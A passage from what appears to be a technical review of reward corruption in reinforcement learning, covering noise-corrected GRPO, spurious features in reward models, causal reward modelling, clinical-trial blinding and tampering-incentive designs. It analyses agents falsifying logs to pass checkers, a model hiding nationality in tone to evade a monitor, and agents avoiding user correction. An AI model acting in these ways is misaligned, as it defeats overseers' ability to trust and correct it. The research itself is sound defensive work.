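Evaluation requires only an accurate average, but training uses the reward for every answer. The equation of Rad and colleagues describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question by calculating its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

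If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.58 and becomes less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Both methods usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that a checker randomly flips some of the true rewards. A correct answer passes with probability Se and a wrong one with probability 1 − Sp. They replace each observed reward Y* with

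(Y* + Sp − 1) / J

which is the Rogan–Gladen formula for a single answer. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.90, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail becomes −0.125. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

In their theory, both error rates may vary from question to question. But whether a reward flips depends on a random draw that is independent of the answer, so two wrong answers to the same question are equally likely to pass, however they are written. In epidemiological terms, the error is nondifferential given the question. Under this assumption, a policy can affect the reward only through whether its answers are right.

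The experiments simplify further by using one pair of error rates for all questions. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates on a fifth of the training data, half with correct answers and half with answers they had made wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs. Since none of the answers came from the model being trained, the estimates would not reflect any patterns in that model's answers that mislead the checker. The next table shows accuracy with and without the correction when training with Dr. GRPO. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and APPS contains programming problems.

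| Task and reward model | J | Model in training | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
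| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains reach 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, but their cause is not obvious. If every reward gets the same pair of error rates, the constant Sp − 1 disappears when Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This is equivalent to leaving the rewards uncorrected, multiplying the penalty for moving away from the original model by J, and raising the learning rate. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe an earlier correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. The natural comparison would be an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty.

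In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the factor 1/J, so correcting the rewards alone has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under true rewards. With both changes, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

They also report results for the reward correction alone, which by their argument should match uncorrected training. With the first reward model, it gave 72.8% instead of 76.5%. If two versions of the same method can differ by almost 4 points, chance could account for most of the improvements in mathematics, since only two of the six are larger. The experiments with artificial noise are more convincing, because the correction helped in all ten settings with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K. For example, when the checker passed 20% of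 wrong answers and rejected 30% of correct ones, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards.

### When the error depends on the answer

Multiplying all the advantages by the same positive number can't change which answers training reinforces. The correction therefore helps when errors only weaken the signal, but not when they cause training to reinforce the wrong answers.

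In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key in which half the answers were wrong. The wrong answers were mistakes the same model had made earlier. Several improved versions of GRPO, including a correction by Cai and colleagues, did about as well as ordinary GRPO and stayed more than 3% below training on clean data. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction failed even when it used the true noise rates.

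The reason is probably that J varies between questions. Where the answer key is wrong, J is below 0 for any model that makes the same mistake. Averaging over all questions hides this, and a correction based on the average still rewards the mistake. Zhu and Kang got better results by correcting 372 of 600 training examples in a set of database queries. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate.

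Error rates also change during training if the model can learn to trigger errors. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they were close to the correct number. By about step 50 of training, nearly every wrong answer passed. Error rates from the start of training would have been badly out of date by then. Current rates would have been little help either, because the correction divides by J, which was close to 0.

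Correcting rewards with accurate, current error rates can still leave the incentive to tamper intact. Suppose half of a policy's answers are honest attempts and half involve tampering, each with the success and error rates of the corresponding policy in the earlier example. Overall, the true success rate is 0.55, the observed rate is 0.70, the sensitivity is 0.918 and the specificity is 0.567.

| | True success rate | Observed reward | Corrected reward |
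|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Tampering answers | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| All answers | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The correction gets the policy's overall success rate exactly right, so it would work for evaluation. But tampering answers still get higher rewards than honest ones, so training would keep making them more common. To fix this, the designer would need a separate error rate for each kind of answer, which requires a way to tell them apart.

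A version of PPI for individual rewards could avoid that problem. Suppose people grade a random tenth of the answers. An ungraded answer keeps its observed reward Y*, while a graded one gets

Y* + 10 × (Y − Y*)

where Y is the human grade. A failure that fools the checker then earns 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the other time, which averages 0. A success that passes always earns 1. The average is right for every answer, whatever caused the checker's error, so tampering no longer pays on average.

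This follows from the formulas of Chen and colleagues, who use them only for evaluation. In training, the occasional huge penalties would make learning unstable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distort the corrected rewards, so the method would need to leave it out. The method also works only if the people grading the sample aren't fooled.

### What the validation data must be like

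The validation data must come from the policy that the designer wants to correct. This policy changes at every training step, so old labels gradually stop applying. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a checker that had no access to reference answers and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That study compared different models rather than stages of training, and Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have hardly measured how a checker's error rates change during reinforcement learning. Rad and colleagues also let error rates drift as the policy and the checker change, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

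The agent must also have no influence over the validation. Suppose the people who grade the tampering policy's work read the same doctored logs as the checker and accept the 36 failures per 100 tasks that the checker wrongly passes. They will count 76 successes instead of 40. Measured against their grades, the checker will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.97 and perfect specificity, and both the Rogan–Gladen formula and PPI will give a success rate of 0.76. A more careful or more expensive grader doesn't automatically solve this. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge used as ground truth.

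The agent must also be unable to predict which of its answers people will check, or it could tamper only with the ones they won't. The obvious precaution is to select the answers at random after the agent has finished.

Meeting these conditions takes much of the work that the checker was meant to save. The next table gives the number of validated tasks needed to estimate each policy's success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The figures come from the variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, and assume that the checker has scored an unlimited number of other tasks.

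| Method | Honest policy | Tampering policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only, ignoring the checker | 323 | 369 |
| Rogan–Gladen, the policy's own error rates | 216 | 2,045 |
| PPI | 151 | 406 |
| PPI++ | 129 | 312 |

For the honest policy, combining the checker with human grades reduces the human grading needed by up to 60%. For the tampering policy, the best method saves only 15%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs more than five times as many labels as ignoring the checker. The estimator's main advantage was that designers could reuse the error rates for other policies, but tampering rules this out. A designer who suspects tampering would therefore do better with PPI++, and should expect to need almost as much human grading as without the checker. Repeating the measurement ten times during training would take about 3,000 graded tasks.

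Some methods can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen et al., 2026) estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But the method still requires the human-labelled answers to come from the same model as the rest, and a range carried over from an earlier policy could exclude the current error rates.

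Cai and colleagues' method, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, updates one of the error rates during training with little computation. It sends about a tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small model, which looks for correct answers among them. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method would miss most tampering, because it re-examines only rejected answers and a tampering agent's failures are among the accepted ones.

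Checking accepted answers often enough to keep training from going wrong may take a lot of true reward. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between a flawed checker and a perfect one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to make a plateau temporary when it would otherwise have been permanent. Where the flawed checker would have made performance collapse, training needed the perfect checker every second step, and the model still kept producing outputs that fooled the flawed one.

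## Does removing known spurious features from a reward model solve the problem?

Correcting a checker's scores leaves its weaknesses in place. If the checker is a learned reward model, designers can try to remove a weakness from the model itself, for example by making it ignore the length of an answer. This often works for the chosen feature, but it can push training towards another spurious feature, and it offers little protection against tampering that never appeared in the training data.

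### How a reward model comes to reward length

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, that people prefer the first of two answers to a prompt with probability σ(r_1 − r_2), where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards the model gives the answers and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Any feature that helps predict those choices is therefore useful to the reward model, whether or not it makes an answer better.

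Length is one such feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an analysis in which a rule of preferring the longer answer reproduced about 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. There are two very different ways this could happen. Careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, while raters care only about accuracy:

length ← care → accuracy → preference

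This is confounding. The ratings are right, but the reward model may learn to reward length because it is easier to detect than accuracy. Alternatively, length itself may impress the raters:

length → rater's impression → preference

Now the ratings are wrong, and the error is differential, as with any grader swayed by presentation.

To tell these apart, a designer could pad some answers without changing their content and ask raters to compare the two versions. Under pure confounding, each version would win half the time. Researchers have run a similar test on confidence. According to Lamparth and colleagues, raters are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers even when the researchers control how assertive the answers are, so confidence sways raters directly.

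The remedy also depends on the source of the bias. Collecting more pairs in which length varies independently of quality helps against confounding, and the same raters can label them. If length sways the raters, their new labels will repeat the mistake, so the designer needs better raters or another source of labels. Sometimes, though, a longer answer is better because it contains more. One attempt to balance training data for length, also cited by Lamparth and colleagues, lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

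Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the standard epidemiological adjustment for confounding to rewards:

adjusted reward(y) = Σ_z r(y, z) P(z)

Here z stands for the spurious features, and the formula averages the reward for answer y over their usual distribution. This requires a list of these features and data on each of them. The formula also doesn't fit Fokoué's own graph of reward hacking, where surface features lie between the response and the predicted reward and so are not confounders. For that case he suggests randomly assigning templates that set an answer's format, provided the templates affect people's preferences only through quality. But if raters respond to format, the templates break this condition.

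### Removing one feature at a time

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known biases. For length, they used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, penalised it and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a phrase of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the accuracy of all five models, by an average of 22.6%.

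The proposed fix edits the model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers h. Fein and colleagues average h over padded answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then replace h with

h − (p·h) p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked poorly for flattery and for preferences about particular language models' styles, which a single direction doesn't capture well. Even for known biases, then, how easily designers can remove them depends on the feature.

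### Three causal repairs

More ambitious methods try to separate what should affect the reward from everything that shouldn't, without a complete list of spurious features.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. Their method, CROME, has a language model identify these attributes and rewrite answers to make one of them better or worse. This produces approximate counterfactual pairs with a known winner. The method also takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. If Δ is the first reward minus the second, the losses are

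pair won by the first answer: −log σ(Δ)

tie: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The second is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so it teaches the reward model to ignore differences in length or style when neither answer is relevant.

Because the designers decide the winners of the new pairs, CROME can counteract both confounding and features that sway raters. However, the original ratings remain in the training data, and the language model may have its own biases. A reward model could also learn from the ties to ignore length only for irrelevant answers. In practice, the ties did help on relevant answers, since every version of CROME with ties beat the version without them.

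Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, their counterfactual pairs let a reward model find the true causes of quality even among a very large number of spurious features. One condition is that changing a causal attribute does not change the spurious ones. They acknowledge that real rewrites can violate this, for example when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. Their method, CROME, is less sensitive to wording than an earlier method called RRM, but is still substantially affected by it. On a benchmark that rewords answers without changing their meaning, CROME's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the original wording, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

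*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the representation itself. Its method shares the name CausalRM with the unrelated method for learning from user feedback. A causal part, z_c, determines the reward, while a non-causal part, z_nc, is meant to hold features such as length and flattery. The training objective, with weights λ_1 to λ_4, is to minimise

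L_pref + λ_1 L_KL(z_c) + λ_2 L_rec + λ_3 L_KL(z_nc) − λ_4 L_adv

L_pref is the ordinary preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry, and L_rec measures the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts. L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, the adversary, which predicts people's preferences from z_nc. The adversary is trained to minimize L_adv, while the minus sign means the rest of the model is trained to increase it.

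Nothing in this objective identifies which features are causal. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of z_nc. Length may then end up in z_c, where it affects the reward. To test the method with an artificial cue, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. That phrase alone would identify the preferred answer 80% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did on clean data (71%). On test pairs where the phrase was uninformative, training with the cue lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the factored model's by only 1.7. But InfoRM, which limits information without dividing the representation, lost only 4.0 points. Most of the protection may therefore come from the limit on information rather than the causal division.

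Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead strengthen the link between the reward and what the prompt asks for. In their graph, the user's intention and some unrelated artefacts both shape the answer, but only the intention should affect the reward:

prompt → intention → answer ← artefacts

intention → reward

Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The decoder sees four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Since these answers share an intention but differ in length and tone, the artefacts should tend to average out. The reconstruction error, s, is low when an answer closely reflects its prompt. If r is the reward, and the subscripts c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for the pair is

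−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k (s_c − s_r))

where k sets the strength of the correction. The extra term is present only during training. The learned reward compensates for it and ends up equal to the ordinary reward minus k × s, so answers that stray from the prompt earn less.

The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The score therefore measures relevance and is a poor guide to quality, and Lu and colleagues warn that it may favour relevant answers that are false. A policy trained on this reward could presumably score higher by restating the question. A refusal of a harmful request also looks irrelevant, and the larger CARP model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on safety questions (88.2% against 89.7%).

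The next table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair of answers correctly. RewardBench is a standard set of such pairs, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Method and test | Ordinary reward model | Best rival tested | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROME, RewardBench, 9B model that compares pairs | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| CROME, RewardBench, 9B model that scores single answers | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
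| Factored model, mathematics | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Factored model, dialogue | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| CARP, RewardBench, 9B model | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| CARP, RewardBench, 2B model | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |

The methods improve on ordinary training in every row of the table, but we can't use these results to rank the methods. The three 9B models with ordinary training differ by up to four points despite having the same base model, and many of the gains are roughly that size.

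Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't show what a policy will do when it optimises the reward. The most direct evidence is for the factored model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a policy trained with it answered 74.0% of problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. The evidence for CROME and CARP comes from using them to pick the best of several answers. When CARP picked from eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

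### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when designers discourage a single feature during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and changed the reward to

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tested three values of λ, with four runs for each. The next table gives the averages. TriviaQA contains open-ended factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice ones.

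| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and answered more of the open-ended questions incorrectly. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at about the original model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change. A designer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty was a success.

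Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their explanation is that spurious features are correlated, so discouraging one changes how much reward the policy gets from the others. Hedging takes words, and reward models already score it lower, so a policy trained to be brief can increase its reward by dropping it.

One of their formulas shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence never changes. Suppose a starting model's answers vary in length and confidence, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the reward is c_1 × length + c_2 × confidence, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy has

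mean length = (c_1 + ρ c_2) / β

mean confidence = (c_2 + ρ c_1) / β

Suppose c_1, c_2 and β are all 1, and longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5). Mean length and mean confidence are then both 0.5. If the designer removes the reward for length (c_1 = 0), mean length falls to −0.5 and mean confidence doubles to 1. If ρ were +0.5, the same change would lower mean confidence from 1.5 to 1. The effect of removing the reward for length therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward model.

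Tests on fixed answers can therefore miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish successful removal from substitution, even if it uses the true reward of every answer. Their proof varies only the starting model, as the example does with ρ, and keeps the test set, the reward and the correction the same. To tell the outcomes apart, designers must train or select with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the results on the true reward and on the other spurious features. None of 30 published studies of such corrections reported all of this.

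They also re-tested two length corrections by having five reward models choose the best of 64 answers. Huang and colleagues' correction subtracts a smooth curve fitted to the relation between reward and length. Across all answers to a set of chat prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward models choose only among answers to the same prompt, and there the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. An epidemiologist would suspect confounding by prompt, since prompts that call for longer answers may also have answers with higher rewards, and would examine each prompt separately. Fein and colleagues' correction reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen chat answers for four.

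The training experiment is better evidence of the harm than of the explanation for it. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether the final policy's rewards depended more on confidence. Accuracy with the largest penalty was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The penalty λ was fixed, not estimated from the reward model's length bias, so it may have punished useful length. The study covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Flattery didn't change significantly, although a separate analysis of eight language models found that answers endorsing a user's bad behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

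### From spurious features to tampering

Adjustment works best for a feature that designers can name and measure, that varies in their data, and that has no value of its own. Designers can name and measure length, and it varies in their data, but longer answers are sometimes better. Flattery is harder to measure, and other features are hard to think of at all. For example, Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that found the reward model from their training experiment favoured triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

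Tampering often can't meet the condition about variation. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can edit the log its reward model reads, and no log in the training data had been edited. Designers then have no edited examples to balance or average, and the preference data don't determine how the reward model will respond to an edited log. Counterfactual pairs could help only if someone thought of edited logs in advance and could produce realistic ones. Once designers have seen the trick, they can add examples of it, but correcting for that trick may leave the agent with an incentive to find another.

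A reward model that ignored every spurious feature would still reward a failed job if a falsified log showed that the tests had passed.

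## Can the agent's influence on its own evaluation be cut?

Designers can't list every way to falsify a log, but they could try to stop the agent from affecting its evaluation at all. Medical researchers attempt this when they blind the people who assess patients. Most proposals for AI instead leave the agent able to tamper and design its training so that it gains nothing by tampering.

### Blinded assessors

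Hiding the treatment from assessors keeps it from affecting the measurement through their hopes or suspicions (A → assessor's expectations → U_Y → Y*).

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Each set of judgements gives an odds ratio, the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. A bias of that size would make a treatment with no effect appear to cut the failure rate from 50% to 39%.

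The error was differential. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups, so they were optimistic about everyone but more so about treated patients. If they had recorded 18% fewer in both groups, the ratio of treated to control failure rates would have been unaffected. Instead, it was 0.65/0.82, or 0.79, times the ratio from blinded assessors. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias, so a grader can distort a comparison by misjudging very few cases.

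*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, found no such effect. It compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which each combine several trials on the same question and included 1,153 trials in total. In the 46 meta-analyses where observers judged a subjective outcome, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18.

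The 2012 study is better evidence that unblinded assessors can cause bias, because it compares two judgements of largely the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may differ in other ways. Unblinded trials may, for instance, be closer to everyday practice and so find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration by the assessors. Mistakes about which trials were blinded would also pull the ratio towards 1. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those in the 2012 study mostly tested surgery or other procedures and had subjective outcomes, so the average may not apply to other trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), a review, concludes that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from comparisons between them. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves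 recommend that researchers keep blinding.

The bias also varied greatly, with ratios in individual trials ranging from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) goes further and states that no analytical technique can reliably correct such bias afterwards. That claim is too strong if researchers have enough validation data, but here the validation data would be blinded assessments, and it is usually simpler to blind everyone from the start.

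### What a grader has to see

A blinded assessor still sees the patient, and what they see can reveal the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials where this happened, such as those in which X-rays showed a ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. Evaluators of an AI agent nearly always rely on evidence that comes from the agent.

The graders in Wen and colleagues' study did not know whether a program came from the model before or after training, yet they approved more of the wrong programs from the trained model. This blinding closed the causal path through the graders' expectations, but the model could still influence their judgments through how it presented the programs.

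Designers can hide more, for example by removing the agent's explanation and showing only its code. But the agent may learn to move the hidden information elsewhere. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

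After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor almost never flagged a problem. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. The rewritten version for a Welsh applicant described the ratio of debt to income as very low, while the version for an otherwise identical English applicant warned of very little disposable income.

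The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone, perhaps because it was already reluctant to mention it openly. Training reinforced the hidden signal because the information improved the later decision and so earned reward, whereas a drug that reveals itself to an assessor does so by accident.

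### Scoring the future with today's reward function

If designers can't stop the agent from influencing its reward, they can try to remove its reason for doing so. Everitt and colleagues (2021) compare several designs by drawing a causal influence diagram of each and checking which paths lead from the agent's actions to its reward.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, the path to remove is A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. Current-reward optimisation removes its second arrow. At time k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

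ordinary agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t)

current-reward agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k)

Both sums run over future times t. The agent can't change Θ_k, which is fixed before it acts. It also gains nothing directly from changing a later Θ_t, because it doesn't use Θ_t to score its plans.

However, the later settings will still guide its later actions. An agent that takes this into account has another path to worry about:

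A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

If an agent currently wants rocks and expects the user to correct it to collect diamonds, it will try to prevent the correction. It does not change the settings, but it walks around the user and delivers rocks. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, so removing the most obvious path of influence wasn't enough.

Another version of the agent plans as if its current reward function will choose all its later actions, even though that function may change. This removes the arrow from Θ_2 to A_2 in the graph it plans with, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a change. It doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it delivers diamonds. But it would be equally indifferent to an accident that damaged its reward function, so designers have to choose between an agent that protects the function and one that lets people change it.

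These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It says nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise, an agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction. The version that ignores future changes doesn't need this assumption.
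- It scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself.

### Learning a reward the agent can't move

An agent could instead plan for the corrections it expects. In direct learning, the agent's aim is to satisfy the intended reward function, and it treats everything the user says as evidence about that function. Changing the evidence doesn't change the aim, so the agent has a reason to influence feedback only if doing so makes the feedback more informative. In the rocks and diamonds example, the agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user is reliable, and it ignores sources it knows to be unreliable.

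Knowing which sources are reliable is difficult because the agent needs a model of how feedback depends on the intended reward and on its own behaviour. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from experience, and the designers have to supply it. This is the identification problem from the No Free Lunch theorem again. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but that doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted.

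Counterfactual reward learning avoids the need for such a model. The designers choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the user, and the agent tries to maximize the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy. In the grid world, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Armstrong and colleagues' learner that used the aim the mother would have given it worked the same way. The medical equivalent is to judge every patient by the standards physicians would have had if nobody had taken the drug.

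This works only if the agent can learn how people update the reward function and if they would update it the same way under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction because the user wouldn't have made it under that policy. For example, if the agent causes a new kind of accident, the user may want to add a rule against it, but under the safe policy there would have been no accident and no new rule.

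| Design | What the agent may still gain from | Behaviour among rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Any change that raises its reward | Sets both settings to +1 and delivers both |
| Current reward function, considers changes | Preventing changes | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | Nothing | Gets corrected and delivers diamonds |
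| Direct learning | Making feedback more informative | Visits the user and delivers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Learning what the function would have been | Predicts the correction and delivers diamonds |

The approaches in the last two rows give the agent an incentive to obtain information. This is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could get it by forcefully interrogating the user. They suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns its reward in one of these ways but is indifferent to changes in the learning process. People could then switch off the learning if it went wrong.

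### When the input is false

None of these designs prevents input tampering, because a correct reward function will still reward fake diamonds if its inputs don't distinguish them from real ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest two ways to give it better information.

One way to prevent input tampering is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen. The reward can then depend on whether the agent visited the tile that adds fake diamonds. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, some such reward function always prevents input tampering, since it can reward only that sequence. In the grid world, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, one step to the right and then stops. But designers who know the right sequence could program the agent to follow it, so the result shows only that a solution exists.

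The other approach is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its sensor shows. Suppose the agent has a model that predicts its future observations. Fake diamonds can disappear from view, leaving the real ones visible again, so an accurate model has to keep track of the real ones. Adding a fake diamond changes what the agent sees but not how many diamonds it believes are in the goal area. Similarly, a physician who knows that a drug distorts a blood test discounts the result.

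The agent could still gain by corrupting its predictive model, unless it plans as if that model will never change. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if the agent is a large neural network. Otherwise, the agent could game the reward function by looking for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

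Everitt and colleagues derive all this from their diagrams and leave others to test whether trained agents behave accordingly. They also assume that someone has solved the separate problem of specifying a good reward function.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval is closer to a practical training method. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start with a supervisor who rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. If the agent had to propose each action and wait for a rating before acting, the action couldn't corrupt its own rating. Waiting for a person at every step would be too slow, so their method separates the action from the rating in another way:

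1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, one to take (a) and one to ask about (k).
3. It takes action a, which may tamper with the feedback.
4. The supervisor rates k, and the agent receives this rating plus any corruption caused by a.
5. Training adjusts the probability of k according to the rating received, and does not use the rating to judge a.

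Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. At first, it chooses each half the time.

| Action taken | Rating received for working | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner gets ratings only for the action it takes, so it receives a rating of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the ratings for both actions equally, so working keeps its true lead of 1 and training makes it more common.

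The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating, c the corruption, and g(k) the change to the policy's parameters that would make k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)]

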